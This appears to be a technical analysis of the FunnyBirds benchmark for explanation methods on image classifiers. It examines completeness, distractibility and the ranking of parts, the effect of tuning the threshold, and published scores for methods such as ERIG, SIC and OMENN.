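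Recording the probability of the original class would remove much of this luck. If a network's probability for J falls from 0.99 to 0.5 when the tail is missing, the tail matters, whichever species the network then ranks first. Nauta and colleagues describe versions of both checks that use the model's confidence, and recommend comparing the results with those for random deletions to account for distortion of the input.

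FunnyBirds largely avoids that distortion by training on incomplete birds, but some combinations of parts are rare in the training set. If each number of missing parts from zero to five is equally common in the altered half of the set, about 4,200 of the 50,000 pictures have exactly two parts left. Divided among ten possible pairs and 50 species, that is about eight pictures of a given species with, for example, only its tail and wings. A network can also learn from other incomplete birds, but a failed PC on a very short list may still reflect too little training on such combinations.

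### Why a correct short list can fail

DC has a more basic problem when a network can recognise a species in several ways. Suppose that J has green eyes, while K, L and M still have black ones. J can then be identified from its eyes alone or from its tail and wings. If the network can use either, the list {eyes} passes PC but fails DC, because the network still recognises J from the tail and wings. The list {tail, wings} also fails DC, because the eyes remain.

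The evaluator can make the prediction uncertain only by removing at least one part from every sufficient set that the network can use. Removing the eyes and tail is enough, because the remaining parts fit both J and K. A list therefore scores better on DC if it covers all the ways of recognising a bird, but it needs to cover only one to get full marks on CSDC. Hesse and colleagues average the two scores together with PC, so a low average may partly result from this difference.

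Whether {eyes} should fail depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the explanation is meant to account fully for the prediction, it should mention that the tail and wings would have been enough too. If a reader only wants to know what was enough to identify the bird, {eyes} is correct and DC penalises it unfairly.

The part counts show how large this effect could be in FunnyBirds. Consider an ideal network that makes full use of the parts it sees and guesses among the species that fit. Fifty species drawn at random have an average of 33.0 different combinations of tail and wings. With only those parts visible, the network can get at most one species right per combination, so it recognises 33.0 of the 50 species on average, for a PC of 0.66. The beak, eyes and feet come in 31.4 combinations on average, so the network still recognises 63% of the species without the tail and wings, and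 DC is only 0.37.

The same calculation for lists of other lengths gives:

| Parts in every list | Expected PC | Expected DC |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Tail, wings | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Tail, wings, beak | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Tail, wings, beak, feet | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| All five parts | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With these lists, it takes four of the five parts to raise DC above 0.9, although two or three are usually enough to identify the species. A real network may rely less on the smaller parts, and a short list would then get a higher DC. The score therefore depends on how many backup cues a network has as well as on the quality of the explanation, so comparing DC between networks is risky.

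Ngo and colleagues argue for including the backup cues too, because every part in a minimal sufficient set is a single point of failure. If someone relies on J's tail and wings and misreads one of them, another species may fit. They recommend explanations that would still rule out every rival after one such mistake, even if this makes the explanations longer.

Their evidence for this is suggestive but limited. OCVE made no errors in the 1,195 cases where every rival differed in at least two of the parts it had read, compared with 22 errors in the 3,529 cases where some rival differed in only one. But OCVE had also tended to read more parts in the first group, and when the researchers controlled for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). For some species, no explanation can meet this standard. J and K differ only in the tail, so any explanation of J depends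 on reading the tail correctly.

Comparing PC and DC on the same image helps identify the cause of a failure. If a list passes PC but fails DC, the listed parts are enough, but the network can also recognise the bird without them. If it fails both, the network lost something it needed in the first test but still had enough to recognise the bird in the second, so the list probably leaves out important parts. Reporting only the average score hides this difference.

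## Scoring whether an explanation leaves out what is irrelevant

An explanation that lists all five parts of every bird gets full marks on CSDC and PC and nearly full marks on DC, whichever parts the network used. Hesse and colleagues added distractibility (D) to FunnyBirds to counter this. D falls when an explanation lists components that don't affect the network's output. Despite the name, a higher score means that the explanation includes fewer of these irrelevant components.

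### Counting what makes no difference

To compute D, the evaluator follows these steps for each test image:

1. Record the target logit for the complete picture.
2. Re-render the picture without one bird part or background object, and do this for each of them in turn.
3. Count a component as irrelevant if removing it lowers the target logit by less than 5%.
4. Divide the number of irrelevant components in the explanation's list P by the number of irrelevant components in the picture.

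The score is one minus the average of these shares over all N images:

D = 1 − (sum of the image shares) / N

In the earlier attribution map example for species A, the target logit is 12, so the limit is 0.6. Only the eyes and feet are irrelevant, since removing them lowered the logit by 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Suppose the picture also has four background objects that don't affect the logit, and each has 1.2 of the map's 100 units of attribution.

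| Threshold t | Components in the list | D | D if only bird parts count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Tail | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | Tail, beak | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Tail, beak, wings | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | Tail, beak, wings, feet | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 | All five parts and all four objects | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.02, the list's only mistake is including the feet. They are one of six irrelevant components if the background objects count and one of two if they don't, so the same list scores 5/6 or 1/2.

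The published definition of D includes the background objects, and the public code probably does too. Hesse and colleagues document a switch that includes background components when the program converts an explanation into a list, and D is the only one of their scores that would need it. They don't document which setting D uses, so anyone who reimplements the score should report whether they include the background objects.

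D also counts background objects, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to most of the networks. Each wrongly listed bird part therefore lowers D less in a picture with more background objects. With 20 irrelevant objects instead of four, listing the feet would lower D by only 1/22.

D also doesn't measure how much of the list is right. A list that contains only the feet scores 5/6, the same as the list of four parts above, although the feet don't matter to the network. Attribution on the bird's body never counts as a mistake, because the body always stays in the picture and so can't be on the list.

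### When the data and the model disagree

CSDC takes its correct answer from the design of the species, while D takes it from the trained network, which can be an advantage. In the earlier example, species J had the sufficient sets {tail, wings} and {tail, beak, feet}. CSDC gives full marks to a list of the tail and wings even if the network ignores wings, while D penalises that list for including the wings. Both give full marks to a list of the tail, beak and feet.

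CSDC and D conflict when a network makes good use of every part. Such a network still recognises J without its wings, because the tail, beak and feet are enough, and without its beak or without its feet, because the tail and wings are enough. Among single-part removals, only removing the tail causes doubt, because J then looks like K. If the target logit falls only when there is doubt, the 5% rule makes the tail relevant and the other four parts irrelevant. Each sufficient set contains at least one of those four, so no list can get full marks on both scores.

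The table shows what different lists would score for a picture of J with four irrelevant background objects. The network guesses when several species fit. The last column averages the two columns before it, as FunnyBirds does.

| List | Average of CSDC, PC and DC | D | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Tail | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Tail, wings | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
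| Tail, beak, feet | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| All five parts | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| All parts and background objects | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The set containing the tail and wings scores highest, which makes sense. However, the other sufficient set scores lower only because it has one more part, and even the highest-scoring set loses points for including the wings, one of the two parts that together identify the bird.

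### How often one part can replace another

The part counts show how common this situation is in the real dataset. Changing only the beak, eyes, feet, tail or wings of a given species produces 3 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 5 = 21 other possible birds. The chance that none of the other 49 species is among these 21 is about

(1 − 21/2,591)^49 ≈ 0.67

In about two thirds of the species, any four parts still identify the bird. An ideal network would give such a bird's species the same probability whichever single part was missing. In the remaining third, usually only one part's removal would change the probability. Averaged over all species, fewer than half a part per bird would be relevant.

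According to Ngo and colleagues, about 41% of the training images show incomplete birds, and training on these pushes real networks in this direction. If the 5% rule applied to probabilities, nearly every part would therefore count as irrelevant, and D would penalise almost any list that named enough parts to identify the bird.

The rule uses logits instead, and these can fall while the probabilities hardly change. If the target logit is 12 and the other 49 logits are 0, the network gives the correct species a probability of 0.9997. If removing a part lowers the target logit to 10, the probability is still 0.998, but the logit has fallen by 17%, so the part counts as relevant. Further training does little to close the gap between the two logits, because the loss is already so close to its minimum.

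D depends on such falls, which depend on how a network adds up its evidence. One network might add 2.4 to the target logit for each correct part, up to 12, while another might reach 12 as soon as it has detected any four. Removing one part lowers the first network's logit by 20% and doesn't change the second's. All five parts are therefore relevant to the first network and none to the second, although both still give the correct species a probability above 0.99 after the removal. An explanation that lists all five parts would score very differently on the two networks.

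The published results suggest that real networks behave more like the first. Hesse and colleagues report that the absolute version of Integrated Gradients, which ignores the sign of the attribution, had a DC of 0.97 and a D of 0.97 on VGG16. An ideal network would still recognise many birds with only one or two parts left, so a DC that high would require lists of four or five parts. Nearly all of those parts would be irrelevant, and D could reach 0.97 only if each picture had more than a hundred irrelevant components. More likely, VGG16's logit usually falls when one of the listed parts disappears.

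If the logit falls when a part is removed, that is a reasonable sign that the network used the part. An unchanged logit is weaker evidence that the network ignored it, because another part may be enough to keep the logit up. Removing pairs of parts as well would catch the cases where either of two parts is enough. This compromise needs only ten extra renderings per picture, fewer than testing every combination would.

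Like D, single deletion removes one part at a time. Hesse and colleagues note in its defence that most explanation methods also give each feature its own importance, so they see little sense yet in testing explanations on how parts work together. This is a fair defence of single deletion, where a simplified explanation is ranked somewhat less accurately. It is less convincing for D, which counts a listed part as wrong because of the same simplification.

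### What 5% of a logit means

As with background independence, the limit depends on the size of the logits. Adding 100 to every logit for the picture of species A would raise the limit to 5.6 without changing the prediction. The largest drop is 5.0, so all five parts would become irrelevant. If D counts only bird parts, a list of the tail and beak would then score 0.6 instead of 1.

Subtracting a number has the opposite effect. If the target logit were 1, the limit would be 0.05 and all five parts would be relevant, so no explanation could lose points for listing any of them. If nothing in a picture were irrelevant, the formula would divide by zero, which is a practical reason to count the background objects.

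The usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't determine this constant. The networks' constants are unlikely to differ by anywhere near 100, since the networks all started from similar weights, but smaller differences could still move parts across the limit. Single deletion avoids the problem because it compares drops with each other, and the constant cancels out. D could avoid it too if the evaluator subtracted the average of all 50 logits and took 5% of the remainder.

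The rule also treats any part that counts against the species as irrelevant, because removing it raises the logit. An explanation that correctly reports such parts as important could therefore lose points. The effect seems small in practice. Taking absolute values makes evidence against a species count as important, but this lowered D for Integrated Gradients by at most 0.02 on any of the three standard networks.

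### Combining the scores

To get a single score for completeness, Hesse and colleagues first average the three scores for what an explanation includes and then average the result with D:

completeness = ((CSDC + PC + DC) / 3 + D) / 2

D therefore has a weight of one half, and each of the other three scores has a weight of one sixth. Two later papers, *SIC* and one by Opłatek and colleagues, instead describe completeness as the plain mean of the four scores.

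ProtoPNet's published results show that completeness is the mean of D and the average of CSDC, PC and DC. ProtoPNet's original scores for those three average 0.92, and its D is 0.58. The mean of these two numbers is 0.75, which is the completeness that Hesse and colleagues report. A plain mean of all four scores would be about 0.84. *SIC* also gives 0.75 for ProtoPNet, so the mistake is probably only in how *SIC* describes the calculation.

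Replacing completeness with a plain mean of the four scores can change how two methods compare. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM and Rollout both have a completeness of 0.81. Grad-CAM is better at leaving out what is irrelevant, with a D of 0.91 against 0.80, and Rollout is better on the other three scores. A plain mean would give Grad-CAM 0.75 and Rollout 0.82.

Completeness weights its two sides equally to stop trivial explanations from scoring well. An explanation that lists every part and every background object gets 1 on CSDC and PC, about 0.98 on DC and 0 on D, for a completeness of about 0.5. An empty list gets 1 on D because it includes nothing irrelevant, and 0 on CSDC and DC because removing nothing can't change the prediction. Its PC is about 0.02, which is chance accuracy among 50 species when the network is shown no parts, so its completeness is also about 0.5. A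 plain mean would favor long lists, giving about 0.75 for listing everything and about 0.25 for listing nothing.

Completeness therefore has a practical minimum near 0.5 rather than 0. The lowest published value, 0.54 for Input×Gradient on ViT-B/16, is hardly better than the score of an empty list.

A harder baseline to beat is an explanation that lists all five parts and never the background. It needs only the outline of the bird and no information about the network. In the example of species A, it would include two of the six irrelevant components, so its D would be 2/3. If the other scores were close to 1, its completeness would be about 0.83, or about 0.95 with 20 irrelevant background objects instead of four. The 24 published combinations don't include a baseline of this kind, so it is hard to tell how much of a high completeness score comes from finding the parts that the network used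 rather than from finding the bird.

### Tuning the threshold

A low threshold t produces long lists, which lower D but raise CSDC, PC and usually DC. Hesse and colleagues choose t automatically to balance these effects, and the natural way to do this is to take the value with the highest completeness. For the map of species A, any value from 0.09 up to just under 0.22 would include only the tail and beak. But the evaluator has to use one value for all the test images, which will be too low for some and too high for others.

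The best threshold for Input×Gradient on ResNet-50 is 0.0162, the second-lowest of the 80 values if they are evenly spaced over the range that Myana and colleagues describe. This suggests that the method spreads its attribution thinly, so even parts with a small share have to be counted.

Input×Gradient still scores low, with a CSDC of 0.74 and a PC of 0.60. One reason may be that it gives many parts a negative sum. When the map's total is positive, no positive threshold t can put such a part on the list. When the total is negative, the limit is negative too, so raising t adds parts. A total of −10 sets the limit at −1 for t = 0.1 and at −5 for t = 0.5, so a part with a sum of −3 enters only at the higher threshold. During the search for the best t, raising it therefore removes parts in some pictures and adds them in others.

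Tuning t makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because a method doesn't lose points just for spreading its attribution more widely than others. However, the published program chooses t in the same run that produces the final scores. This probably doesn't inflate the results much, since there are 500 images and only one number to choose. But completeness then reflects the best list an evaluator could extract from a method's maps. Someone explaining a classifier of real photographs has no sufficient sets or re-rendered images for tuning t, and may get worse lists from the same method.

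Completeness can also stay almost the same while the lists change. When Opłatek and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's boxes with similarity maps, the corrected scores for inclusion fell and D rose, so completeness moved only from 0.75 to 0.74. The change was larger in their first experiment, which the erratum replaces, with PC falling from 0.91 to 0.40 and D rising from 0.58 to 0.83. Shorter lists would produce the rise in D, which they called surprising. Reporting D separately from the other three scores shows whether a method tends to list too much or too little.

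### Features that help without being related to the class

So far, an irrelevant component has been one that the network doesn't use. In some benchmarks, a feature is instead irrelevant if it has no statistical relationship to the class. The two definitions differ for suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the class by themselves but help a model predict it from other features.

A pixel inside a faint shape might have a value of 6, of which 1 comes from the shape and 5 from background noise. A neighbouring pixel outside the shape has the same noise and a value of 5. The neighbour's value is 5 whether or not the shape is there, so it can't be used alone to detect the shape. But subtracting it from the first pixel's value removes the noise and leaves the 1 that comes from the shape, so a good model would use both pixels.

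Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark around this effect. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T-shaped or L-shaped figure made of four blocks, or both. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background's pixel values instead of adding to them.
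- In the third task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the last task, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

For each task, Clark and colleagues used three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, noise blurred so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, and greyscale photographs. The blurred noise creates suppressors, because pixels just outside a shape carry nearly the same noise as those inside.

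The accuracy figures suggest that the models took advantage of this. On the linear task with independent noise, the simplest model, a logistic regression, was 89.7% accurate. With blurred noise it reached 100%, even though the shapes were fainter. Blurred noise is similar across the whole shape, so a model couldn't easily average it out using only the shape's own pixels. The logistic regression probably subtracted the surrounding pixels instead.

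Clark and colleagues nevertheless count attribution to the surroundings as a mistake. They treat a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class or connected to it by construction. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, the correct answer includes the positions of both shapes, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. SMERF, by contrast, gives no credit for marking where a missing object would have been.

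One of their scores is the share of attribution that falls on the correct pixels, the same as mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. Like D, it penalises only what an explanation wrongly includes, so a map doesn't lose points if the model used only some of a shape's pixels. Another score, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the correct pixels. It penalises attribution to suppressors next to the shape less than the first score does. A map whose attribution had to move 10 pixels on average would score about 0.89, even if none of it was on the shape.

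They compared sixteen explanation methods with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random values and the image itself. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random values or edge detectors. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the maps to find what distinguishes the classes. It doesn't by itself show that the maps misdescribe the models, because some of the attribution counted as false may be on pixels the models used.

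Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, argue for a similar standard. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none, and want explanations to mark only the signal. They reason that a feature with no information about the label can't help to predict it. That is true if we count the information a feature provides in combination with others, but not if we count only what it provides alone, because suppressors carry no information alone and can still help to predict the label.

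Their formal definition requires the signal to predict the label as well as the whole image does, and the distractor to contain no information about the label. The signal is the smallest region that meets both conditions. In the two-pixel example, the pixel inside the shape doesn't predict the label as well as both pixels together, so the neighbouring pixel must be part of the signal. A suppressor that improves the best possible prediction is therefore relevant under this definition, whereas Clark and colleagues treat it as irrelevant in *XAI-TRIS*.

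For FunnyBirds, the same definition would make all five parts relevant in every picture. Each part comes in several variants, so even the eyes change the odds that a bird belongs to a given species, and no part can be in the distractor. An explanation that listed the whole bird would then be correct, even for a network that ignored the wings. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem about recovering the signal also doesn't cover data of this kind. It requires that the smallest region that fully predicts the label leave no clues to the label outside it, but a bird's remaining parts usually do offer some.

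When removing distractors changes a network's output, Bhalla and colleagues propose changing the network. Their method alternates between finding a small region that preserves the output and adjusting the network so that the rest of the image matters less, while keeping its predictions close to the original's. The adjusted network is easier to explain, but the explanation may leave out a distractor that the original relied on, which a developer looking for faults in the original would want to know about.

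FunnyBirds takes the opposite view, because it measures relevance by intervening on the network. The lighting in its pictures varies at random, so a network might use the colour of a background object to judge whether a tail is red or only looks red in that light. If removing the object lowered the target logit by at least 5%, D would not penalise an explanation for listing it, although the object carries no information about the species. The network could also use the bird's body to judge the tail's colour, but the benchmark can't detect this because it never removes the body.

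For an explanation of a particular model, the second view is more convincing. A feature that changes the output is part of how the model works, and leaving it out would hide a way the model can fail, such as when the background object is missing. But Clark and colleagues have a good point about readers, who will probably assume that a highlighted background object is typical of the species. An attribution map cannot show that the network used the object only to correct for the light. A benchmark can test for both problems by scoring the map against the measured effects of removing features and separately reporting how much attribution falls on features unrelated to the class.

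## Reading the published scores

The newest FunnyBirds scores are for Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), which Myana and colleagues introduced in November 2026. Like the original Integrated Gradients, ERIG follows the network's output along a path from a black image to the real one. At each step, it divides the change in output among the pixels, giving more to those with a larger squared gradient. A temperature setting keeps the shares from becoming too unequal. The comparison methods were Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Blur Integrated Gradients, Guided Integrated Gradients (which takes a path that avoids large gradients) and IDGI (which makes the shares proportional to the squared gradients).

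SIC, a network from 2025, classifies a bird by comparing it with three stored training images of each species. It uses the same kind of layers as the B-cos network, so it can divide a logit among the pixels. The paper *SIC* compares the network with BagNet, ProtoPNet and the B-cos network.

In *OMENN*, Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues (2024) rewrite a network's calculation for one image as a single matrix whose entries add up to the target logit. They compare this method with those Hesse and colleagues tested in 2023.

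| Explanation | Network | CSDC | D | SD | TS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| ERIG | ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| ERIG | ViT-B/16 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| SIC | Its own | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| OMENN | VGG16 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| OMENN | ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
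| OMENN | ViT-B/16 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The last column is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity, recomputed here from the individual scores. Newer papers such as *ConEx* (2026) still use this average.

The size of a reported improvement depends on which methods are compared. Myana and colleagues report that ERIG's completeness is 3.4% higher on average than that of the next-best method, but they left out the absolute version of Integrated Gradients. In 2023, that version had a completeness of 0.97 on VGG16 and 0.92 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.97 and 0.93 for ERIG. ERIG's completeness is clearly higher only on ResNet-50, at 0.91 against 0.87. Its advantage in target sensitivity is larger, at 0.12 or more on every network.

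It can also be hard to tell which part of a method produced an improvement. On VGG16, OMENN amounts to Input×Gradient plus the contribution of the network's constant terms. Input×Gradient has a CSDC of 0.79 and a TS of 0.69, while OMENN has 0.93 and 0.97. But Wróbel and colleagues also discard negative contributions, remove outliers and smooth the map. Their results don't separate the effect of this cleaning from that of the constant terms, so the same cleaning might give Input×Gradient some of the gain.

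### The 2023 baseline

Later papers take most of their comparisons from the 24 combinations of explanation and network that Hesse and colleagues tested. They ran six explanation methods on all three standard networks, and two more only on the vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Each cell gives CSDC, D and SD, in that order.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92, 0.97, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.59 | 0.89, 0.90, 0.65 |
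| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.96, 0.97, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.79, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.89, 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.94, 0.87, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.74, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.91, 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.80, 0.84, 0.73 | 0.82, 0.63, 0.56 | 0.79, 0.83, 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.89, 0.92, – | 0.94, 0.78, – | 0.95, 0.85, – |
| Input×Gradient | 0.79, 0.94, 0.55 | 0.74, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.74, 0.43, 0.51 |
| Rollout | – | – | 0.86, 0.80, 0.76 |
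| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.91, 0.90, 0.74 |

RISE hides random regions of the image many times and records how the output changes. Chefer LRP adapts Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to transformers.

The other four combinations are networks with explanations of their own. ProtoPNet's SD is the corrected value.

| Network | CSDC | D | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| B-cos network | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
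| X-DNN | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Later papers often copy these numbers. *SIC* repeats the 2023 scores exactly for its three rival methods. Myana and colleagues give scores to three decimals, but every individual score for Integrated Gradients is the 2023 value followed by a zero, so they probably copied that row too. Copying saves computing time and is reasonable when the network is the same, but a number that appears in four papers may come from a single run. Copying also spreads mistakes, as happened with ProtoPNet.

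### Reading CSDC and D together

CSDC and D are most informative as a pair. A program that ignores the network and lists each bird part and background object with probability p would get a poor pair of scores. On average, it would list a fraction p of the irrelevant components and get a D of 1 − p.

The program's CSDC depends on the species. For species J from the earlier example, the expected CSDC is the average score of random lists of each length, weighted by how often the program produces that length. The last column shows this expected CSDC when p is set to match each explanation's D.

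| Explanation | D | CSDC | CSDC of random lists with the same D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Input×Gradient on ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The random values would be somewhat different for other species, but the gaps between the rows are large enough for a rough diagnosis.

ProtoPNet has a high CSDC score but a low D score because it lists too many components. It covers 93% of a sufficient set on average, but also lists 42% of the irrelevant components. A reader can be fairly confident that the important parts are on the list but can't tell which ones they are.

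Grad-CAM on the vision transformer has a low CSDC and a high D because it lists too little. It includes only 9% of the irrelevant components but misses a quarter of the best-matching sufficient set. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps like Grad-CAM's are incomplete because they locate things poorly and the bird parts are fairly small. If attribution spills from the beak onto the bird's body, the beak may drop off the list, but D doesn't fall because the body can't be listed.

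The benchmark has already tuned the threshold to balance the two sides. A lower threshold would add the missing parts, but it would also add irrelevant components, which have similar shares of the attribution. If the tuned value is the one with the highest completeness, any lower threshold would reduce D by at least as much as it raised the average of CSDC, PC and DC.

Input×Gradient on the vision transformer is close to random. Its CSDC is 0.74, slightly above the 0.71 that random lists would get. Its SD of 0.51 is almost exactly what a random order of parts would give, and its completeness is close to that of an empty list. Only its TS of 0.67 is clearly better than guessing, so the map does respond to the class being explained.

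An average can also hide two opposite faults. Input×Gradient produces many negative values, and when a map's total is negative, even a background object with almost no attribution gets onto the list. The method might therefore list nearly everything in some pictures and very little in others. Plotting each picture's list length would show whether this happens.

On ResNet-50, the absolute version of Integrated Gradients has a CSDC of 0.95 and an SD of 0.53, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.06. The method finds enough parts to identify the bird, but its scores give almost no indication of which parts matter most. It is good enough for finding out which parts the network used, but not for choosing which part to change first.

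Some faults don't show up in any of the six scores. Hesse and colleagues compared 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet highlighted in test images with the prototypes they matched, and only 510 shared a bird part with their prototype. They also tested counterfactual visual explanations, which swap regions between two images until the network's prediction changes. When the two birds had the same viewpoint and differed in only one part, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair exchanged regions with no part in common, such as an eye and a neck. These mismatches would confuse a person even if the explanation covered the important parts well.

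### The same method on different networks

Integrated Gradients has a CSDC of 0.92 on both VGG16 and ResNet-50, but its D falls from 0.97 on VGG16 to 0.81 on ResNet-50. It therefore lists 3% of the irrelevant components on the first network and 19% on the second, although the pictures are the same.

The lower D of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 probably comes from the network rather than from a weakness in the method. Across the 2023 study, ERIG and its competitors, and OMENN, twelve methods have scores on both networks, and all twelve have a lower D on ResNet-50. They include LIME and RISE, which don't use gradients.

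ResNet-50 may depend less on individual parts, which would lower D even for the same list. Suppose a picture has ten irrelevant background objects and an explanation lists all five bird parts. If removing any part lowers VGG16's logit by at least 5%, D is 1. If removing either of two parts lowers ResNet-50's logit by less than 5%, those two also count as irrelevant, and D for the same list is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83.

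SD fits this account because it is lower on ResNet-50 for all eleven methods with an SD score, as it should be if more of the drops in the logit are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. DC fits less well. It should also fall if ResNet-50 has more ways to recognise a bird, and it does for ten methods, but it rises for LIME and RISE. The average number of irrelevant parts for each network would show whether the account is right, and anyone running the benchmark could easily report it.

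Hesse and colleagues conclude that networks differ in how explainable they are, because every method they ran on both VGG16 and ResNet-50 had a higher overall score on VGG16. But ResNet-50 isn't harder to explain in every respect. Integrated Gradients has a TS of 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 0.92 on VGG16, and Input×Gradient has 0.80 and 0.69.

The published scores also provide less evidence about the networks than about the methods. Myana and colleagues and Wróbel and colleagues both used the trained networks that Hesse and colleagues had published, so all twelve methods explain the same copy of VGG16 and the same copy of ResNet-50. Another trained copy might behave differently.

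The ranking of methods changes with the network too. On VGG16, Grad-CAM has the best overall score of the six methods from 2023, at 0.86. On the vision transformer, it scores 0.66, well behind Integrated Gradients at 0.82. RISE scores higher than Input×Gradient on VGG16 and the vision transformer but lower on ResNet-50. OMENN scores higher than every 2023 method on VGG16 and the vision transformer, but on ResNet-50 it trails both versions of Integrated Gradients.

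### Networks that explain themselves

ERIG explains an already trained network, while SIC, BagNet and ProtoPNet are networks whose explanations come from their own calculations. The same tables include both kinds, but their scores measure different things.

When ERIG and Integrated Gradients explain the same ResNet-50, the network's predictions and irrelevant parts are the same for both, so any difference in D comes from the explanations and their thresholds. When SIC replaces ResNet-50, the new network may make different mistakes, which changes which images count towards CSDC. It may also ignore different parts, which affects D, and it may need more or fewer parts to recognise a bird, which affects PC and DC.

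SIC scores higher than the B-cos network on D (0.97 against 0.86) and TS (0.95 against 0.89). Some of this improvement may come from a network that has learned the task better, since SIC also has higher accuracy (0.99 against 0.96) and background independence (0.99 against 0.87). To separate this effect from that of better explanations, an evaluator could apply the same outside method, such as Integrated Gradients, to both networks. If that method's scores rose from B-cos to SIC by as much as those of the built-in explanations, the improvement would come mainly from the network.

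BagNet is relatively easy to explain because it scores small image patches, 33 by 33 pixels each, separately. A map of the patch scores is therefore close to a full account of its calculation. Hesse and colleagues think this may be why it came first overall in their study.

Even so, its SD is 0.76, which corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.52. A patch centred outside a part can still include some of it, so removing the part also changes scores that the map assigns outside it. If a network this simple gets 0.76, the highest SD an attribution map can realistically reach may be well below 1.

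The simplicity lowers accuracy on real photographs. *SIC* reports that a BagNet with even smaller patches classified 62.3% of pictures correctly on a dataset of 120 dog breeds, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 83.5% for SIC. BagNet's accuracy on FunnyBirds is 1.00, so the benchmark doesn't reveal this weakness. Someone choosing a self-explaining network should therefore check its accuracy on the intended task as well as its explanation scores. Someone who already has a trained network can use these scores only as a reason to consider replacing it.

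### Which conclusions from 2023 have held

The finding that has held up best is that explanations are poor at ranking parts by importance. In 2023, the highest SD score was 0.79, for RISE on the vision transformer, and none of the three newer methods reaches it. On ResNet-50, the best result for any method applied to the finished network is IDGI's 0.615, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.23. Compared with Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, ERIG improves completeness from 0.86 to 0.91, but SD only from 0.59 to 0.61. The only score above 0.79 is 0.83, for the corrected ProtoPNet with similarity maps.

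The ProtoPNet error gave some reason to suspect that other low SD scores also came from bugs. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) makes this less likely, because it independently reproduced RISE's published SD scores closely on all three networks. It also gives RISE a score of 0.302 in a separate FunnyBirds test, but this doesn't conflict with the reproduced scores, since that test changes the images in other ways and uses different settings for RISE.

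*SIC* also suggests that the scores are low because PI adds up attribution without adjusting for the size of the part. This explanation is less convincing for maps whose values add up to the logit. Removing a large wing removes everything it contributed, so the wing's total attribution is the natural number to compare with the drop in the logit. Dividing by area would give the contribution per pixel, which could rank a small eye with high attribution per pixel above a wing that matters more.

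VGG16's advantage over ResNet-50 has also held. All six methods added since 2023 have a higher overall score on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, though they were tested on the same two trained networks. BagNet's overall score of 0.90 is still higher than those of ERIG, SIC and OMENN, but only by about 0.02, and SIC and ERIG on VGG16 both have better completeness scores than BagNet. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single number is enough to compare methods, and such a small gap between such different systems supports that doubt.

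Other conclusions no longer hold. Integrated Gradients was the best general-purpose method in 2023, with an average overall score of 0.83 across the three networks, but ERIG now averages 0.86. Methods designed for transformers have also lost their advantage. Chefer LRP had the best overall score on ViT-B/16 in 2023, at 0.86, but ERIG, which works on any network with gradients, now scores 0.88.

The assessment of ProtoPNet was partly wrong because the coding error caused the model's poor ranking of parts. After the correction, its contrastivity is still not far above guessing.

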